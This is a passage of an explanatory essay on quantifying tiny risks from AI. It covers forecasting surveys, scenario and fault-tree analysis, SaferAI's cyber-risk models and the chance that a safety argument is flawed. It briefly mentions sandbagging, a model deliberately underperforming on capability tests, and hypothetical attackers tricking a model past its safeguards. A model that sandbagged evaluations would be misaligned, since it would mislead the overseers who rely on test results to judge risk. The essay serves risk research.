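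The sceptics' low figure also depended on the time limit. When the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and added some very bad outcomes short of extinction, the sceptics answered 30% and the worried group 40%. Quoting only the 0.1% would give a misleading picture of the sceptics' views on AI.

Events since the tournament haven't shown which group to believe. The organisers later checked 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Experts who predicted more long-term risk were not meaningfully more or less accurate on these questions than other experts.

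### Percentages and odds

The public survey gave the most striking evidence that the form of the question affects the answers. In its first version, respondents gave percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The organisers then gave people from the same sample a follow-up survey that began with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians had fallen by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

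The public's estimate could therefore have fallen above or below a regulator's limit of one in 100,000, depending on which questionnaire the regulator chose. The answers also contradict each other. When asked for percentages, the public gave a median of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for extinction from AI by 2030. The probability of extinction by 2100 must be at least as high, since it includes extinction by 2030, yet when asked for odds, the public gave a figure for 2100 that was 300 times smaller.

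The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't conclude from the survey that percentages inflate small risks or that the odds version revealed what people really thought. The format may have mattered, because percentages may remind people of elections, where most probabilities lie between 5% and 95%, while "1 in X" may remind them of lotteries. But the examples could explain most of the difference. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and both medians in the odds version fell just beyond the example of the president.

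A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Further groups could see lists of examples that stop at 1 in 100 or continue to 1 in a billion. If people give lower probabilities when the list goes lower, their answers mostly reflect the researchers' choice of examples.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected tournament participants less. The employee reasoned that most of the experts had already thought through their views, and that superforecasters should be more at ease with probabilities than educated members of the public. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison of formats tested only members of the public. Even if the effect on AI experts were only a thousandth as large,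 it would divide their answers by about 600 and turn a median of 3% into one in 20,000.

The experts may also have been anchored by the background material for the AI question, which listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The experts' median of 3% is close to most of these. But the superforecasters had the same material and gave a median about an eighth as high, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer.

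### Ways to ask better

Morris proposed experiments to test how well people can judge tiny probabilities and which methods help. A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The available remedies are sensible, but most are supported by reasoning rather than by evidence that they make answers more accurate.

Small probabilities are easier to read as odds than as percentages. Few people will confuse 1 in 100,000 with 1 in a million, but it is easy to lose a zero in 0.001%. Pinsent suspected that odds are also more natural for thinking about rare events. The public survey shows that a questionnaire with odds and examples can greatly lower people's answers, but not that the lower answers are better. For a safety decision, a format that makes people understate the risk is more dangerous than one that makes them overstate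 it.

Pinsent also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. The expert decides whether the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrows it down. This stops people from settling on 1% because it is the smallest number they normally use. The starting point may still influence their answers. An analyst could start half the panel with the highest range and half with the lowest, and compare the results. If the two halves differ by a factor of 100, the analyst should not present the panel's answer as accurate to within a factor of ten.

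Another option is to ask experts to compare the risk with events of known frequency. Morris gives the example of asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning, a technique psychologists use to measure perception. A series of such comparisons can narrow the answer to a range without making the expert invent a number. This works only if the expert has a rough idea of how rare the comparison events are and if the risks cover the same period, unlike a lifetime risk from lightning and a yearly risk from AI.

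A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space, so one in 100,000 is as easy to mark as one in ten. But respondents who have no idea of the probability may choose the middle, which is one in 100,000 on a scale that runs from certainty to one in ten billion. An analyst hoping for that answer could therefore get it from a panel that knew nothing about the subject.

Simple consistency checks take little effort and catch some errors. In Pinsent's example, an expert puts the probability of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics. The software shows the expert that these answers imply natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and the expert can then revise either number. Such checks would also have caught the tournament participants who gave lower probabilities for later deadlines. They can't detect the error when an expert's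 answers are consistent but all a thousand times too high.

Grilo suggested splitting the question about extinction into several smaller ones, and guessed that this would produce much lower estimates, though these wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Psychologists have described an "unlikelihood effect", in which people who see the small probability of each path to an outcome judge the outcome as a whole to be less likely. For example, if there are four separate paths to a disaster, each with a chance of one in 400,000, the total chance is one in 100,000, but a person who has just read "one in 400,000" four times may give a lower estimate. In experiments in 2024, much of the effect came from people misreading the information, so clearer wording may prevent much of it. It is still safer for the analyst to add the probabilities than to ask experts for an overall impression.

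Training might help people convert between formats and notice inconsistent answers. Training them to be accurate is harder, because forecasters almost never get feedback on one-in-100,000 events. Morris proposed testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. A forecaster might study the rules of a simulated world, estimate how often a disaster occurs, and then learn the answer. Good results would show that people can reason about tiny probabilities when they understand the system that produces them. Whether the skill carries over to forecasts about advanced AI would remain uncertain, because nobody can supply the rules there.

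The tournament tried one remedy on a large scale by scoring participants on how well they predicted others' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.088% is about one in 89,000 a year, close to the figure a developer might want to claim.

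Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' answers well also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The method also favours people whose views are near the middle of the group. Those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI. The method also cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a percentage scale raises the whole panel's answers to 1%, the participant who predicts 1% gets the best score.

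### Comparing answers with and without safeguards

Direct estimates may be more useful when a regulator wants to compare policies. Morris recommended asking how likely a harm is under each policy, not only how likely it is overall. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (large language models) in July 2025. The institute's work on biological and cyber risks from AI has also covered safeguards, and its chief executive says that experts and superforecasters have tended to agree fairly closely on these topics.

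The relative difference between two estimates can be accurate even when both estimates are wrong. The Delphi experts' estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% under pragmatic mitigations, a cut of 44%. If the way of asking had made both figures ten times too high, the true ones would be 2.15% and 1.2%, and the cut would still be 44%. This works only if the error multiplies both answers by about the same amount. It fails when people round to whole percentages, because their answers can't show the effect of a safeguard that reduces a risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

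Even if experts agree on how much a safeguard cuts a risk, they need to know the starting risk to tell whether what remains is below a threshold. A safeguard that removes 90% of the risk brings it down to one in 100,000 only if it started at one in 10,000, and experts' direct answers are a weak basis for that starting figure. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of forecasters, and much easier to use an analysis that explains the mechanisms. Critics can also check the particular steps in such an analysis.

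## Building a scenario analysis step by step

Breaking an event into steps can support a very small probability. Suppose a company wants to show that criminals are very unlikely to use its AI model to help carry out a cyberattack on a chemical plant that releases toxic gas and kills more than 1,000 people. The company's analysts expect two serious attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete four steps. For each step, the analysts estimate the chance that attackers who have completed the earlier steps will complete it too.

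| Step | Chance, given success so far | Expected number a year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make an attempt | – | 2 |
| They get the model to help despite its safeguards | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They reach the plant's control system | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| They disable the automatic shutdown | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| The gas kills more than 1,000 people | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

The result is 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00001 disasters a year, or one in 100,000. No probability in the chain is smaller than one in 200.

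Splitting the scenario into steps can greatly reduce the evidence needed. The chance per attempt is one in 200,000, so by the rule of three it would take about 600,000 attempts without a disaster to support the figure directly. Setting 95% upper bounds of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005 on the four steps separately takes 14, 29, 59 and 598 trials in which the attackers fail, or 700 in total. The real number would be higher, because test attackers would sometimes succeed and we can be less confident that all four bounds hold than that any one does. The last probability would also have to come from computer simulations and past accidents, since nobody can run 598 trials that release gas over a town. Even so, the steps give the company questions that someone could investigate.

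### Three questions

Many risk analysts work from a definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list with one row for each scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. For Kaplan and Garrick, the risk is the whole list:

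*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) objects to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. For instance, a one-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-100 chance of a single death both average 0.01 deaths. The paper instead sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at each scenario is the chance of at least that much damage.

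One of their examples is a train carrying spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. The chance that an accident exposes at least one person to the smallest dose in their table is about one in 85,000. The chance that at least 100 people receive the largest dose is about one in 13 million. Whether the risk of the journey is below one in 100,000 therefore depends on which harm is meant.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate frequency from probability. The frequency is how often a scenario would occur if the world could repeat the same year many times. The analyst doesn't know the frequency, so they describe it with a probability distribution, and might be 90% confident that it is below some value.

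### Forwards and backwards

The table of the chemical plant attack shows one path through an event tree. An analyst builds the tree by starting from an initial event, here an attempted attack, and working forwards, adding a branch for each way the next step could turn out. On other branches, for example, the attackers never reach the control system, or the safeguards hold.

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from the harm and asks what must have happened just before it, then what must have happened before that. "Gates" connect the causes. At an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability of at least one is

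1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₘ*)

Suppose attackers can get the model's help either by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, which has a 0.15 chance of working, or by using a stolen copy, which has a 0.06 chance. If they can try both, the chance that at least one works is 0.201, which might be where the 0.2 in the table comes from. If they must choose one method, and half of them choose each, the chance is 0.105.

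People can also check some of an event tree's predictions before any disaster happens. According to the table, attackers with the model's help would reach a plant's control system about once in 25 years. If this happens twice in the first three years, the company has strong reason to doubt its forecast of one in 100,000.

### From 560 attacks to nine

The non-profit SaferAI has adapted these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose the scenarios, divide them into parameters, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what an AI system can do, estimate how much AI raises each parameter, and combine the results. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cybercrime and espionage.

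To choose scenarios, the SaferAI researchers described each attack by its actor, target and method. The actors ranged from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Combining the categories gave 560 possible attacks, far too many to model. The researchers removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that had been common and that AI could make easier. They ended up with nine, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states.

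Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by past frequency favours familiar attacks. They defend this because their estimates cover only the next 12 months, when entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. That argument is fair for average losses from cybercrime, but much weaker for a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000. An unfamiliar attack could be rare compared with ransomware and still be far more likely than that.

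Each scenario then has four kinds of parameter: the number of actors, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In the chemical plant example, the two attempts a year might come from 20 criminal groups that each try once a decade. It helps to estimate the number of groups and their rate of attempts separately, because AI could attract new groups, let existing ones work faster, or both.

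The SaferAI researchers divide the chance of success further with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as gaining first access to a network or moving between machines inside it. They had to decide how detailed to make the steps. Narrower steps are easier for experts to judge and show where a defence would do most good. But a detailed list of methods leaves some out, while an expert who estimates the overall chance of "getting in" can allow for methods nobody has written down. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate separate steps, so that the combined number matches no attack that could happen.

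### Seventeen coin tosses

A common objection to this kind of analysis is that multiplication can make any risk look small. Seventeen steps, each with an even chance, multiply to one in 131,072, though no single number on the list would look suspicious. Experts' reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make the estimate too low. If ten steps are all practically certain, but an expert gives each of them 90%, the estimate falls by 65%.

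The objection is right about badly built chains. An analyst can go wrong by forgetting that each step's probability depends on the earlier steps having succeeded. Attackers who have reached a plant's control system have already shown skill. If 5% of ordinary criminals could disable the shutdown, but 30% of those who reach the control system could, an analyst who uses the 5% makes the total six times too low.

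Another mistake is to include steps the attackers don't need. Adding "they stay undetected for a month", with a chance of 0.1, divides the estimated risk by ten, even though the attack might take less than a month. An analyst can also leave out other ways to cause the release. If attackers could cause it without touching the automatic shutdown, the 0.05 doesn't apply to them.

SaferAI's rules address most of this. Its researchers ask for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded. They exclude steps that help the attacker but aren't required, and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. An analyst can also test a chain by asking other experts for the combined probability of several steps. In the example, the chance of getting from the model's help to a disabled shutdown should be 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If a second panel says 5%, at least one panel is wrong by a lot,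 and the company can't use the lower figure until someone finds out which.

### Baselines and benchmarks

SaferAI's third step is to estimate each parameter for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The researchers used police and government statistics, case studies, and reports from security companies. An expert reviewed each scenario. The data are poor. Criminals rarely publish their failures, victims often don't disclose attacks, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic.

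To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending a scenario to one of the experts. He objected to all three, which shows that he read carefully and could recognise a bad number. But the test involved only one person, and it gives little evidence about errors that he and the researchers might share.

The baseline matters because some of the risk would exist without the company's model. Suppose that attackers without the model would have a 0.02 chance of reaching the control system and a 0.01 chance of then disabling the shutdown. Two attempts a year would give a risk of one in 500,000. An attempt is 25 times as likely to end in disaster when the model helps, so 96% of the one in 100,000 risk comes from the model's help.

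The next step is to choose indicators. Hardly any data directly show how AI changes the success of real attacks, so the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts then estimate each parameter, assuming that a particular task is the hardest one the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this with Cybench.

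Once experts have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, an analyst can look up the estimate for a new model without consulting them again. But the link between solving a test task and helping a criminal still rests on the experts' opinion. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email.

For each estimate, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss the first round in an online workshop and then answer again. As with any elicitation, the format of the questions can still influence their answers. Most of the answers can be ordinary probabilities such as 5% or 20%, which is an advantage over asking directly about the disaster.

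### Best guesses, means and medians

The last step is to combine the estimates. SaferAI fits a distribution to each expert's answers and then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible risks instead of one number.

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be simpler, but it usually gives too low an answer. People tend to report the mode, the value they think most likely, and the mean can be much higher. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

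(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the mode and *b* the highest. If the company's analysts think two attempts a year most likely, but anything from 1 to 15 possible, the mean is four attempts. That alone doubles the risk.

Uncertainty about the probabilities has the same kind of effect. Suppose each of the four follows a lognormal distribution, with a 5% chance that the true value is more than three times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a third of it. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then ln 3/1.645, or 0.67, and the mean of each probability is 1.25 times its median. If the four errors are independent, the mean of the product is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times its median, and the product's 95th percentile is nine times its median.

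| Statistic | Disasters a year |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 41,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 11,000 |

An analyst can therefore truthfully report one in 100,000 as the median when the mean is more than twice as high. People have disagreed about which of the two to report in AI forecasting. "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, carried the uncertainty about each step through a similar chain. It argued that most of the resulting distribution lay at low levels of risk, and its headline figure was a central value well below the mean. Critics replied that decisions should be based on the mean.

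For a decision made now, the critics are right. If an activity has a 99% chance of being perfectly safe and a 1% chance of causing a disaster once in 1,000 years, the median risk is zero, but the chance of a disaster next year is one in 100,000. An insurer that charged according to the median would collect nothing and still have to pay the claims. Kaplan and Garrick likewise equate the probability of a given amount of damage with its expected frequency, which is a mean.

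The median is still useful because it shows that the risk may well be lower than the mean, and research into whether it is could be very valuable. The mean also depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution, which experts know least about. That is a reason to examine the upper end closely rather than ignore it, which would make the estimate too low.

A regulator should say in advance which statistic a limit applies to. If the mean has to be below one in 100,000, the median in the chemical plant example must be below about one in 244,000. If the company has to be 95% confident that the true frequency is below the limit, the median must be below one in 900,000.

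### Results from the nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues measured the risk in their cyber scenarios as the average economic damage per year. They compared attackers with no AI, with the best AI systems of autumn 2025, and with a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 systems, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and was generally higher still with the hypothetical system. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single parameter accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

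Most of these numbers came from an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Human experts provided the numbers for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was far larger, and could be more than ten times the simulated one. The mean of the human distribution lay above the middle half of the values because a minority of very high values largely determined it.

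Damage appeared to fall in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because of the method. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or slow down attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and present the study as a starting point that others can criticise. The study makes disagreements easier to locate, since a critic can see whether two estimates differ over the number of attackers or their chance of success. But it is not yet evidence that the method works for probabilities as small as one in 100,000. The nine scenarios are mostly familiar kinds of attack, the output is average damage, and the researchers say that extreme losses need separate modelling.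 Nobody has yet compared the estimates with what later happened.

### One cause behind all four steps

So far the chemical plant example assumes that the attackers are criminals of ordinary skill. Suppose there is a 1% chance that in a given year they are a state's cyber unit, with experts, money and plenty of time. This is a common cause, because it weakens every safeguard at once, and suppose it raises all four probabilities to 0.5. The expected number of disasters in such a year is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. Multiplying by the 1% chance of such a year gives a contribution of 0.00125 expected disasters per year.

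So a possibility that the analysts consider 1% likely adds 125 times the risk they calculated. The total is now about one in 800 a year, and the original scenario makes up less than 1% of it. If a state's involvement also meant 20 attempts instead of two, the total would be about one in 80.

To keep the added risk below one in 100,000, the company would have to show that the chance of a state attack is below one in 12,500 a year. That would mean directly judging a very small probability about the intentions of foreign governments, which is the kind of judgment the company set out to avoid.

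The increase in risk depends on how many safeguards the common cause affects. If the state's unit were better only at reaching the control system and disabling the shutdown, and those two probabilities rose to 0.5, the added risk would be just one in 200,000. This is why engineers value protections that work in different ways. A mechanical relief valve with no network connection may stop a release even if the attackers control every computer in the plant.

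The analysts' mistakes can have a common cause too. The calculation of the mean assumed that their errors on each step are independent. If they have underestimated the attackers in general, and every probability is three times the median, the risk is 81 times as high, or about one in 1,200. SaferAI allows for some of this by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates are used together.

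Murray and colleagues otherwise treated dependence fairly simply. An analyst can add the attackers' skill to the model as a variable that influences several steps, or link the probabilities mathematically without naming a cause. The team left out the more advanced of these techniques, and did not model the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack if it succeeds more often.

They also describe a common cause specific to AI. All their estimates depend on tests of what a model can do, and those tests may understate its abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The estimates for every scenario would then be too optimistic at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability that the tests understate a model's abilities to matter more than any other parameter.

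### Scenarios that nobody listed

The attack on the chemical plant is only one way the company's model could cause such a disaster. If the company's limit of one in 100,000 a year covers every way, and there are 30 equally likely ones, each must stay below one in three million a year. The attack in the example would reach the limit by itself.

Missing a scenario can undermine the claim much more than misestimating a listed one. If the analysts overlook a single path with a frequency of one in 1,000 a year, the true risk is about 100 times their total of one in 100,000. This is called the completeness problem. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that the number of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finite list is incomplete.

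Kaplan and Garrick accept the criticism but point out that it applies equally to whatever society would do instead of building reactors. They suggest adding a row to the list, called "other", for everything the analysts haven't thought of. The analysts then give that row a probability, as they do for the rest, and can use as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

Including an "other" row is better than leaving it out, but a short record without events still can't justify giving it a very small probability. To show from experience alone that unlisted disasters contribute no more than one in three million a year, we would need about nine million years without one. Five years of use without one supports an upper bound of about 0.6 a year.

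The record for the "other" row also undercounts surprises, because analysts add each unexpected event to the list as a new scenario, and the row goes back to having no events. If an industry has had three kinds of accident in the past 30 years that nobody foresaw, then three surprises in 30 years is fairer evidence for this row than none. Those accidents may have been much less serious than the disaster in question, but they are evidence of how complete the earlier lists were.

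People are also bad at noticing what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. A second group did the same after the researchers had removed three branches from the tree.

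The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have. If the missing branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cars, for example, the group would have put about 20 of those under unrelated causes. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible explanations. People may not think of causes they can't see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Whatever the explanation, the mechanics had probably seen plenty of cars with flat batteries and faulty ignitions. A panel reviewing a list of AI catastrophes has no such experience to help it notice gaps, so its approval is weak evidence that the list is complete.

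### Separating the writers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of scenarios. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

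Their model is an American programme for terrorism insurance, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions give the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so every insurer works on the same event. But the published exercise covers only losses, not the probability of the attack. It is good evidence that insurers can estimate the consequences of an event that has never happened, but no evidence that they can estimate its probability.

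Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely only on history consider only the first group. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can assess them. In the researchers' mathematical model, scenario writing gives better estimates than history alone, under certain assumptions about the costs of the work.

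They also conclude that the two teams should stay independent. This makes sense because adding details to a story tends to make it more believable, even though each one makes it less probable. Someone who has spent a month writing a story may be the worst person to estimate its probability. Writers who know they will have to defend a probability may also drop their strangest ideas too early.

The proposal is a sensible response to the pruned fault tree, since it gives someone the job of finding the missing branches. But it rests on a mathematical argument, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty. Even after 200 stories, nobody would know how much of the risk lies in unwritten ones. Two teams could write scenarios separately and compare their lists to get a rough indication. If most of one team's serious scenarios are missing from the other's, there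 are probably many more to find. A large overlap would be less informative, because both teams may have relied on the same sources.

### The cost of thirty scenarios

SaferAI's published figures imply 900 estimates for its ransomware scenario. Nine experts each estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. Each estimate included a best guess, two limits and a level of confidence. The researchers had already reduced the work by skipping any step whose probability was at least 85% without AI.

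Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. If that means 40 to 80 hours, a panel of nine would spend 360 to 720 hours on each scenario. Thirty scenarios would take 10,800 to 21,600 hours, or roughly six to twelve years of full-time work for one person. These totals exclude the time of the staff who build the scenarios, collect the baseline data and run the simulations.

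Finding the experts may be harder than paying them. SaferAI approached 43 people for its ransomware panel, and nine agreed. At that rate, recruiting a new panel for each of 30 scenarios would take nearly 1,300 invitations, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm. If the same nine people worked on every scenario, they would need up to two and a half years, and the AI system would probably be obsolete by then. Simulated experts are much faster, but the ransomware comparison gives little reason to trust their totals yet.

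A company with a limited budget should therefore choose carefully which uncertainties the experts investigate. In the chemical plant example, removing all uncertainty about one of the four steps would lower the mean risk by a fifth. Finding out whether there is a 1% chance of a state attack could change the mean risk by a factor of more than 50.

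## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose the company in the chemical plant example settles the question of state attackers and calculates a mean risk of one in 100,000 a year. Its simulation allows for uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not for a mistake in the model itself, such as a missing path or an error in the code. The figure is therefore the probability of a disaster assuming the analysis is right.

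### What a small chance of a flaw does to the total

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the other possibility. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, *A* that the argument behind the estimate is sound, and ¬*A* that it is flawed. *P*(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*)

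A safety report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), so its readers have to estimate the chance that the analysis is flawed and the risk if it is. Suppose the report gives one in 100,000, but the risk is one in 100 if the analysis is flawed. A 0.1% chance of a flaw doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000. A 1% chance raises it to about 11 in 100,000, of which 10 come from the possible flaw. Refining the analysis to reach a lower figure would then barely reduce the total, which would still be about 10 in 100,000 even if the report gave one in a billion.

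Larger estimates are much less sensitive to possible flaws. If the analysis gave 10%, the same 1% chance of a flaw would only change the total to 9.9%.

### How often careful work is wrong

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk analyses, so Ord and colleagues look at how often scientific papers are retracted. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about six in every 100,000. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It is at best a rough guide, because some retractions are for misconduct and biomedical papers are not risk analyses.

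People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts probably have more time and are better at arithmetic, and Ord and colleagues think a reasonable guess for them is one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets that found error rates of around 88%.

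Most of those errors were probably harmless. The formula uses the chance of a mistake big enough to change the conclusion, which must be well below 88%. But none of this evidence suggests that such mistakes are nearly as rare as one in 100,000.

To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. *T* means that the background theory is adequate, *M* that the model built from it is adequate, and *C* that the calculations are correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

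*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M* | *T*) × *P*(*C*)

Their examples include a failure of each kind. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about, so he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation error was a bug in a search routine in the standard Java software library, which went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

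For the chemical plant, the theory includes the belief that benchmark scores indicate how much an AI model can help real attackers. The model is the chain of four steps, and the calculations are the simulation. If the company is 99% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculations, the chance of a flaw is about 3.1%. If the risk is one in 100 when the analysis is flawed, the total risk is about 32 in 100,000.

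### The argument about particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on physics experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Some feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. In 1999, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that if these produced dangerous strange matter, astronomers would see stars explode more often than they do. The physicists put the risk below one in 500 million per year of operation.

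Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. That possibility would add more risk than the physicists' upper limit, unless the chance of disaster given a mistake was below about one in 1.5 million.

After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

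Ord and colleagues take this as a warning, since experts had relied on a flawed report about a possible end of the world. But the limit from the repaired argument was lower than the original one. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) may be very small.

The debate about the Large Hadron Collider depends on the same term. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and asked for further analysis.

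A physicist could answer that most conceivable mistakes in a safety report would leave the collider harmless, so 0.15% is too high. Neither side can measure this probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the collider's safety argument, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A one-in-a-trillion chance that he was mistaken, combined with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster if he was, would give a probability of 10⁻²⁴, which is negligible but still ten million billion times his figure.

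### When the worst case is certain failure

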